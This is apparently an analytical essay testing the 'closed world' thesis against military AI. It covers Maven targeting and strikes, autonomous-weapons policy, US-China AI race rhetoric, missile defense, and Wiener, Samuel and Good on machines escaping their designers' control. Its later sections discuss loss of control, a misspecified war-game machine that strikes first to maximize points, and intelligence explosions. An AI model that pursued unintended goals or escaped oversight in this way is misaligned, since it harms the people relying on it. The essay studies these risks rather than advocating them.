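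In the AI Now Institute interview *What is AI Part 2 with Lucy Suchman*, Suchman says robots have succeeded where engineers could effectively close the world around them, as on an assembly line, and that even there people fill the gaps. This gives the closed-world reading a testable form. Automated weapons should do best where there is little they could misidentify, for example against missiles approaching a warship, and worst in a village where fighters and farmers wear the same clothes.

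### A target's path through Maven

In April 2017 Work signed the memo that created Project Maven. Intelligence analysts were spending about 80 percent of their time on routine tasks, and the Pentagon wanted software to find objects in drone video for them. Google took the contract, then abandoned it in 2018 after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. The most detailed critical account of the result is Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay from a newsletter, which appeared in revised form in *The Guardian*. Its author worked from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so the details may differ from what soldiers use. In outline, a target goes through these steps:

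1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sensors supply data. Operators once had to search eight or nine separate systems for it, and Maven puts everything on one screen.
2. Software for recognizing images and combining sensor data marks possible targets and gives each a level of confidence.
3. An operator turns a mark on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The target then appears on a board like those that offices use to manage projects, and moves from column to column.
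4. The software ranks the aircraft and munitions that could hit the target, and an officer picks one of the options.
5. Depending on who is using the system, the package goes to another officer for approval or directly to the unit that will attack.
6. The unit strikes, and somebody has to judge what it hit.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people worked on targeting. In Army exercises with Maven, 20 soldiers handled the same volume. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work, each has 72 seconds per decision.

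Critics think the model's categories begin to replace the world between the second step and the third, when an uncertain mark on an image becomes a named target on the board. The later steps deal with how to hit it. Jon Lindsay, who served as a naval intelligence officer before he studied targeting as a scholar, saw this happen with PowerPoint. Once a target had its own slide, people found it harder to question the assumptions behind it, and the folder of supporting documents kept growing.

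The categories can return at the last step, when a strike is recorded. Suchman cites a 2012 report in *The New York Times* that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence later proved them innocent. General William Westmoreland used a similar rule for the "free bomb zones" of South Vietnam, where anybody who remained counted as an enemy. Under such a rule, officials can record a strike on the wrong people as a success.

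On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, American forces hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military facility. Nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013, although the building had for years been a school, separated by a wall from a neighboring Revolutionary Guards base. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings. The essay blames the speed of the process and, citing Edwards, compares Maven to Igloo White.

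The case fits the closed-world reading well in one respect, because everyone who relied on the database was using an outdated picture of the town that anyone could have corrected by looking at other sources. But the fatal misclassification came from an old list, not an AI model. People made a very similar mistake without Maven in 1999, when the CIA proposed a Yugoslav government office in Belgrade as a target. Its analysts located the office using three outdated maps, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy instead. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before.

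The role of speed is also less certain than the essay suggests. American forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first three weeks, or about 12 an hour. The first morning was surely busier than the average, and planners may have considered many targets they never struck. Still, a team that size could have spent much longer than 72 seconds on each target, and the essay does not establish how long anybody spent on the school.

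### The person who approves

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that the usual safeguard, having a person approve each strike, is enough. She draws less on the history of computing than on Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, philosophers who worried about people adapting themselves to their machines. In *Death Machines* (2018), she argues that military technology encourages people to treat the ethics of killing as a technical problem with a calculable answer. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and human control, she argues that people who work at a system's speed and see only what it presents to them lose much of their ability to judge its recommendations morally. Edwards described the armed forces fitting operators into machinery, and Schwarz asks whether operators who fit that well can still be responsible for the result.

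An airstrike near Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009 suggests that the problem does not depend on automation. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered. Suchman retells a reconstruction by the scholar Wilke, based on transcripts and documents from the NATO-led force. Georg Klein, the German colonel in charge, had been watching grainy video from a bomber that then left to refuel. To get more aircraft, he reported an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy, although no troops were there. The American pilots who arrived could see that something was wrong and repeatedly questioned the order. The German air controller told them that, according to intelligence, everyone below was hostile, and they dropped their bombs, acting on the colonel's classification of the crowd despite what they saw. More than 100 people died, most of them probably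 civilians.

Slower procedures may help. John Fyfe, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, studied the American-led air operations center during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers led some of the shifts. They took more time to consider risks and sometimes stopped an attack. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. The British also worked under stricter rules, so Fyfe's comparison cannot separate the effect of their caution from the effect of the rules. But it suggests that some of the delay that Maven's designers want to remove was useful.

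### Precision and its defenders

One serious reply from military advocates of these systems is that people make terrible mistakes without them. Robert Work cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. In half of the cases where forces hit civilians or something else they were not allowed to hit, a person had misidentified the target. Work hypothesized that AI would do better and called it "a moral imperative" to find out. Charles Dunlap, a senior Air Force lawyer, had already made a similar argument that precise weapons and constant surveillance had transformed air power, and that the Army's counterinsurgency manual had relied on lessons from the 1950s to the 1970s. Gregory, a critic of the drone program, notes that most sources show civilian deaths in Pakistan falling after a peak in 2009–10.

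Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, disputes the claim to precision. Her argument depends on a distinction that Chamayou had also drawn, between hitting what you aim at and aiming at the right thing. For example, Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of high-value individuals, recommended 50 of the early strikes on Iraq's leaders in 2003. The bombs hit what they were aimed at, but none killed the person it was meant for.

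This distinction does not refute Work, though, because he was talking about choosing targets. Software might well identify a tank in a blurred image better than a tired analyst does, which would save lives. But to compare their error rates, somebody has to establish who the dead were without using the categories that marked them as targets. Igloo White's truck counts went wrong because they lacked such an independent check. Suchman points to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose reporters compiled their own records of drone strikes case by case. In a more popular essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she accepts that countries have valid reasons to keep armed forces, but wants the money for algorithmic warfare to go to de-escalation and negotiation. A reader can accept her demand for independent counts without agreeing that the money should be redirected.

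### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the hardest recent case for the closed-world reading. Both armies use many small drones that cost hundreds of dollars rather than millions. Many small manufacturers and volunteer workshops build them. A pilot flies one from a cellar or dugout a few miles from the target, watching its camera feed through goggles, while other drones may be searching for the pilot. This is very unlike the center in Thailand, whose staff were in no danger from the people they were bombing. Both sides in Ukraine can also watch the other from the air.

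Some features of the closed world fit the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian units share observations on digital maps, and drones have made a wide strip on both sides of the front so visible that soldiers can hardly move by day. Westmoreland predicted something like this in 1969, when he described battlefields on which his forces could "destroy anything we locate". He expected an automated battlefield within ten years, but imagined that only one side would have it.

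The reason for adding autonomy is also different. Jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link to the drone in the last stretch of a flight, so engineers have given some drones software that can keep following a target the pilot has chosen. This solves a practical problem and does not depend on a vision of global control. The closed-world reading can explain why the Pentagon keeps paying for systems that are supposed to give a complete picture, but it does not explain every step toward weapons that act by themselves.

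### Rules and contracts

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Judgment can come earlier, for example when a commander decides where and when to switch a weapon on. In terms of the Maven example, the policy barely addresses how good a picture that person has when deciding.

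AI companies have tried to set limits of their own. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours. After the Minab strike, much of the public argument was about whether Claude had chosen the school. Artificial Bureaucracy calls this a distraction, because language models joined Maven only in late 2024, to summarize documents and answer questions, and other software finds the targets. That may understate their influence, since a summary can strongly affect the decision of an officer who has only a minute to read it. But the essay is right that refusing achieved little, because the work went to another company both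 when Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 and when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

Governments have not agreed on limits either. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*, says that more than 100 states wanted new law, and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a treaty within a year. But the convention requires the consent of all 128 parties. Russia still objected after an all-night session that ended on November 21, so the conference only asked states to work out by consensus an instrument that may not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result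 to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. A state that expects to build better weapons than its rivals has an ordinary reason to avoid limits on them, even without a fantasy of total control.

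## Does it fit the talk of an AI race?

Autonomous weapons are part of a wider competition between the United States and China, which American politicians and executives often describe as a race to build the most powerful AI. Their language is closer to Edwards's closed world than almost anything written about drones, but their policies fit it less well. By late 2026, both governments were also talking about a danger from AI itself.

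### The race in its own words

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do). He wanted billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

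Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies to improve the next systems, and fit many years of progress into one. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and its owner could overpower an opponent as easily as the American-led coalition had defeated Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so he wanted strict security in the laboratories and a trillion-dollar program of computers and power plants. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake." Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, and this financial interest is a reason to check his argument, though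 it doesn't refute it.

In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses who would own such a project, how to pay for it and how to keep spies out. It asserts that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has people or access inside them. General Vandenberg had already invoked the atomic bomb project in 1949, when he asked for the same urgency for air defense.

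In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project because they expected China to notice and respond. They proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any power that sought sole control of superintelligence would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. This version most resembles Edwards's account of two nuclear forces joined into one system. Each side would watch the other's computers for signs of a breakthrough and would have to decide from outside whether a large training run was dangerous. A mistake could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent, as a faulty chip might have done in 1980.

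Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had used simpler language that January. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." The Biden and Trump administrations have both used similar language. Biden administration officials told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning, and the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance."

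Three features of the closed world recur in these texts. The world has two blocs, and other countries matter mainly as customers or allies of one of them. No one is outside the contest, because whoever wins would set the terms for everyone. Safety comes from technical superiority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

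But a race, unlike a siege, has a finish. Containment was a policy for holding on indefinitely, while Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a decisive moment after which the loser cannot catch up. Beall (2025) told a House committee that there were two races with China, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. Edwards's history is a good guide to the first, but the second depends on what the technology can do, which a history of Cold War language can't determine.

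### Two shields

The Cold War idea has returned most literally in missile defense. Edwards called Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 "an ultimate high-tech version of the closed world," and found it remarkable that the public liked a plan most scientists thought completely unworkable. Like SAGE, it was designed to shield the country with weapons directed by central computers.

David Parnas, a software engineer, made the best-known technical objection after he resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the program on computing. The software would have to work in its first real battle. Its programmers could not know in advance what decoys and tactics the attackers would use, and nobody could stage a realistic test. Parnas concluded that even if the software worked, nobody could have justified confidence in it. Other advisers answered that a looser design, in which groups of weapons could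 fight without central direction, would need less perfect software. That would have reduced the problem but given up the single picture of the battle that made the shield attractive.

In January 2025 Trump ordered a new missile shield, which his administration later named the Golden Dome. The plan combines satellites that detect and track missiles, interceptors on the ground, and interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile soon after launch, before it could release warheads and decoys. Launching satellites costs far less than it did in the 1980s, which helps the plan. But Albon (2025) reported in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* that the interceptors are the main cost, and that a system meant for both small and large attackers would need a much more robust design than past estimates assumed.

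A rough calculation shows why the interceptors cost so much. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. If an orbiting interceptor can, in that time, reach any missile launched within 800 kilometers of the point below it, it covers about 2 million of the earth's 510 million square kilometers. If the interceptors are spread evenly, only about one in 250 is in range at any moment. The defender therefore needs about 250 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 2,500 to stop ten launched together from one area, assuming none miss. Orbits that pass more often over the launch sites improve the ratio, but an attacker who adds ten missiles still forces the defender to add many interceptors.

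The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, said it could reach $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion* (2026). Still, the CBO's upper figure averages $60 billion a year, and the administration requested $17 billion for the program.

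By October leading senators doubted both the price and whether the shield would work. In November Republican-led appropriators cut the request in a draft bill, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Their stated complaint was that the administration was counting on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, to finance the program. The committee thought this "threatens" the program's success.

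Edwards's account can explain why politicians return to the idea of a shield every few decades, although engineers raise much the same objections each time. It explains the appropriators less well, because officials who believed in total protection should have been reluctant to cut funding for it over a question of budget procedure.

### Containing chips and models

Containment of AI began with hardware in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Training a large model takes thousands of such chips, and only a few companies can make them, so officials used them as a chokepoint. The policy drew on the work of a national commission, chaired by Schmidt, that had called in 2021 for tighter controls and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer reports that some of the officials also believed the first country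 to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed its view of how to win it. David Sacks, the president's first AI adviser, said that victory meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack," and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted tighter controls on chip sales to win the same race. Since the need to beat China has been used to justify both selling it chips and withholding them, that need does not by itself explain the policy. Commercial interests explain a good deal of the difference between the two positions.

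By November 2026 the result was a compromise. The most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. That week the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including those on data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

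This is a leaky container in Edwards's sense, since officials tightened the rule on sales and then found that customers could rent instead. Unlike a leaky defense against nuclear bombers, though, a leaky control can be useful even if it only raises a rival's costs and delays it by a year.

Models are harder to contain than chips, and they also spread out of China. Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Zhang Xiaoru (张晓茹, 2026) described their spread as a success in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a July survey of AI governance for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Zhang named Airbnb, DoorDash and Siemens among the companies turning to Chinese models, and reported that these models had overtaken American ones in weekly use on one large platform.

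Zhang wrote that open Chinese models had made AI much cheaper to use, especially for developing countries, and complained that a few developed countries were putting up technical barriers to protect a monopoly. In this account, a food-delivery company's choice of software is a move in a contest between states, much as American officials once saw local wars as part of the struggle with Moscow.

The companies probably wanted something cheap that worked. American officials could still have good reason to worry about the trend. A downloaded model need not send data to China, but it could contain hidden flaws, and a business that depends on one supplier's updates is vulnerable to that supplier. An inspector could examine these ordinary security questions one model at a time.

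### Does the story make itself true?

The Transformer article argues that the race is largely an American invention. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The country's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths toward AGI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would require. Talk of a race has also been useful to American companies. In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI."

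The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research centers that the article credits with shaping the chip controls. This disclosure counts in favor of its independence. But some of its evidence has aged quickly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and that the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training." It seemed to the writer that Chinese companies now took AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

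The story could fulfil itself whatever China wanted at first. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country can be careful or can rush. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the careful country gets 0. Being careful is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to rush. A story that raises this estimate from 40 to 60 percent makes rushing the better choice, even though neither country's wishes have changed.

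If only one number changes, so that a country that rushes alone gets 5, then rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and talk can't be the cause of the race. The critics and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about this number. He thinks that arriving first brings a decisive advantage, which corresponds to the 5. People who think AI will spread like electricity, with many countries benefiting, put the number lower. Both sides should also consider how likely the winner is to be able to control what it built, since a country gains little from arriving first with a system that escapes it.

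There is some direct evidence that talk of a race affects China. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Chinese scholars have also objected to the race framing in public. In the speech *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, argued that no country can control AI alone because AI depends on global supply chains and the movement of researchers. In a *People's Daily* interview (人民日报 2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi warned against an "arms race" and said that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would.

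The criticism also comes from the American right. A commentary published by the Daily Caller News Foundation compares the race story to the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow. That belief helped draw the United States into Vietnam. The modern equivalent, the writer argues, is the idea that "Superintelligence is easily controlled and that China desires it."

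Defenders of the race story answer that the rivalry existed before anyone gave it a slogan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that China has the talent, the political will and long-term investments, and lacks only the best chips. It warns that American economic and military dominance would collapse if China gained a decisive advantage. Bessent said that Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks. One can expect two large military powers with opposed interests to compete over a useful technology without accepting the whole closed-world picture. The critics' best evidence is about how companies have exaggerated that competition for their own purposes, and it doesn't show that the competition is unreal.

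### When both rivals fear the machine

If talk of an AI race is closed-world discourse, it should place the danger in the other bloc. Events in 2026 do not fit this well. In May, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump still said he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within days, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control."

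Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, but the next day he told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails." Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. The Maven system shows that such a rule can mean very little if the person has only a minute to decide.

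The more surprising text came from Beijing three days before the summit, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), roughly "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance." Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also worries that automated command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Edwards made almost the same criticism of American and Soviet warning systems.

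Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Its importance is easy to overstate. The essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. It also serves Chinese interests, since it blames export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries for destroying the trust that cooperation requires. In the autumn, Chinese officials had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

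But the essay could have attacked the export controls without mentioning human extinction, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of these risks. If fear of machine takeover were mainly a product of American Cold War culture, we wouldn't expect to find it in a Chinese party journal. Chinese officials could have picked up the fear from Americans, since they read American research and follow the warnings of American companies. But officials who distrust Washington had little reason to accept an American fear that they thought baseless.

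Edwards could reply that a closed world can contain a common danger. The Cold War superpowers both feared accidental nuclear war, and they installed a hotline in 1963 while remaining rivals. In *Colossus* the common danger is a machine. This is a fair defense, but it makes the idea explain less, because a concept that covers both enemies fighting each other and enemies cooperating against a third fits nearly any pair of rivals.

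The rivalry has not ended. In the interview where he described the agreement on human involvement, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The *Qiushi* essay recommends that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, because distrust between the major powers has made joint work on military AI difficult.

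## What does the thesis say about systems that escape their designers?

Officials in Washington and Beijing now say that people must keep control of AI. People can lose control of a computer system in at least four ways, and Edwards's history deals with only some of them:

- The system breaks, as when a faulty chip produced the false missile warnings of June 1980.
- The system works, but its users mistake its picture for the world, as Igloo White's operators did when recorded truck noises fooled the sensors.
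- Two systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as Edwards feared the American and Soviet nuclear forces might after a false alarm.
- The system works, its picture of the world is accurate, and it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended, as Colossus does when it prevents war by ruling everyone.

Edwards documents breakdowns, false pictures and the danger of escalation with real machines. His examples of machines that turn against their makers' purposes are mainly film characters, such as HAL and Skynet. The systems he studied could hardly have done so, since computers like SAGE's ran fixed routines.

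The remedies for the other failures don't work well against an unintended goal. A standby computer like SAGE's would make the same choice if it had the same bad goal. Comparing displays, which exposed the false missile warnings, would not help either, because the machine's information would be accurate. More time to decide would help only if people could see what goal the machine was pursuing and could still stop it.

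The history Edwards studies includes something close to an unintended goal, although people pursued it rather than machines. The watch officers who met their quota of database queries exactly, and the Igloo White staff who counted truck kills, could tell the measure from its purpose, even if they worked toward the measure. A machine that has only the measure cannot make that distinction.

### Wiener's war game

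Some scientists argued during the Cold War that real machines could acquire goals nobody intended. Norbert Wiener, whose wartime predictor had failed as a weapon, made this argument in a Chicago lecture in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who held that belief assumed they could always interfere with a machine and change its policy.

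Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine reviews finished games, calculates which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control."

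That is too strong, because losing to a program is different from losing control of it. The programmer could still switch the machine off, and it could only move checkers. But Wiener's example does show that a designer may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do, which matters more when the machine can do something dangerous.

Wiener thought learning machines would quite likely help decide one day when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. Their programmers would have to train them on war games, which officers already used. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

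Suppose, with invented numbers, that the game awards 10 points for destroying an enemy base and deducts 10 for losing a city. Holding fire scores 0. A first strike that destroys 60 bases and loses 50 cities scores 100, so a machine that maximizes points will strike. The designer could prevent this by deducting 100 points per city, but the machine would still ignore fallout, allied cities and everything else the designer forgot to score.

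Wiener compared such a machine to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

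The factory owner could have stopped production at any time, but did not know that he should. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. An off switch doesn't help someone who finds out too late what the machine is doing. Wiener therefore wanted designers of machines that act quickly and irrevocably to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

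Wiener's war machine is the kind of system that Edwards wrote about, and it too substitutes games for experience. But Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault and is not military. Wiener also criticized military computing. After the war he announced his opposition to nuclear weapons and refused to do military research, according to a text that Schultz (1999) posted to the nettime mailing list. Edwards's description of a fantasy of control fits the officers who trusted command systems much better than it fits Wiener, who thought such systems would get out of control.

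Wiener's machine does its damage when every part is working, but many people in the 1960s feared a breakdown instead. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel in which a burnt-out condenser leads to the bombing of Moscow. In Pomona, California, test missile launches made automatic garage doors fly open, and residents wondered whether opening their garages might launch a missile.

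### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. In his view, a machine had no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, produced nothing that people had not put into it. Any intentions it seemed to have, he thought, were the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derived from them by rules the programmer had specified.

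Newspapers took up the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page with a headline in which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. IBM had a commercial reason to reassure people, and its biggest computer contract had been for SAGE. So in this exchange, a military contractor's employee denied a danger that an opponent of military research had warned about.

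Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on one. A wish-granting paw is a problem because it does exactly what someone tells it to do. In the war game, "strike first" is a subsidiary intention that the machine derives from "maximize points." By Samuel's definition, that intention belongs to the programmer, who never wanted it and might be horrified by it. The two men could agree that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, but they disagreed about whether people know what they have put in.

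In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), Samuel called AI neither a myth nor a threat to man. Two years later he explained his reasons to *Fortune*, in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had understood how to instruct them, so people would stay in control. He said the checkers program beat him because it had a perfect memory and great speed, not because it had knowledge he could not have.

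Samuel's checkers program is awkward evidence for this. To write it, he had to understand how a machine could improve its play, but he did not have to become a better player himself. If that is true of other skills, people could build a machine that plans or persuades better than they do without understanding how it does so.

Samuel also allowed an apparent exception, which was that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of the people who built it. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells are connected. Burck estimated that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection.

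That estimate is far too high by the article's own figures. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would cost $500 million and the trillion connections $10 billion, for a total of about $10.5 billion, which is close to some estimates of what SAGE cost. The sum reaches a quintillion only if every cell connects to every other. Samuel's own reason was better, because nobody had a wiring diagram and money could not buy one. Researchers later got around this problem by building large artificial neural networks and letting training set the strength of each connection. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI, dates the success of this method to 2012. A network trained this way can do something without its designers first understanding how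 it does it.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on the argument while commenting on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. The comments also show how much Wiener's views changed after 1952, when he thought that computers would stay far simpler than brains and that their dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings," not from any independent will. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, but nobody had yet built the machine Wiener described, so his warning remained untested.

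### Good's last invention

The fear of being surpassed by machines is older than the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. In 1951 Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as adding that humans as a species would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn off the power at strategic moments. Turing did not explain how people might lose that ability.

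The British mathematician I. J. Good was more specific in a December 1958 lecture at IBM, which the company issued the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He supposed that engineers would one day build a machine, perhaps for $100 million, good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. He thought the important step would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings."

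Good also worried about the speed of the change. He doubted that a mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so people might go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because gradual progress would give people time to adapt.

The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Burden and colleagues credit it with originating the idea of an intelligence explosion, although the idea was already in the IBM lecture. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and people would fall far behind. The first such machine would be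 the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but that depends on how much each machine can improve on the one before. If every machine designs a successor that is 50 percent better, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the improvement halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, no successor will be more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first. In either case, one machine that can outwit its overseers is enough to raise the problem of control.

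Good's condition about docility is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. People who ask a machine how to control it can trust its answer only if they already have some control over it or some reason to think it shares their aims. Good expected the first such machine to be largely an artificial neural network that learned from rewards and punishments, much as a child does, but he does not explain in the paper how its teachers would know which aim it had learned.

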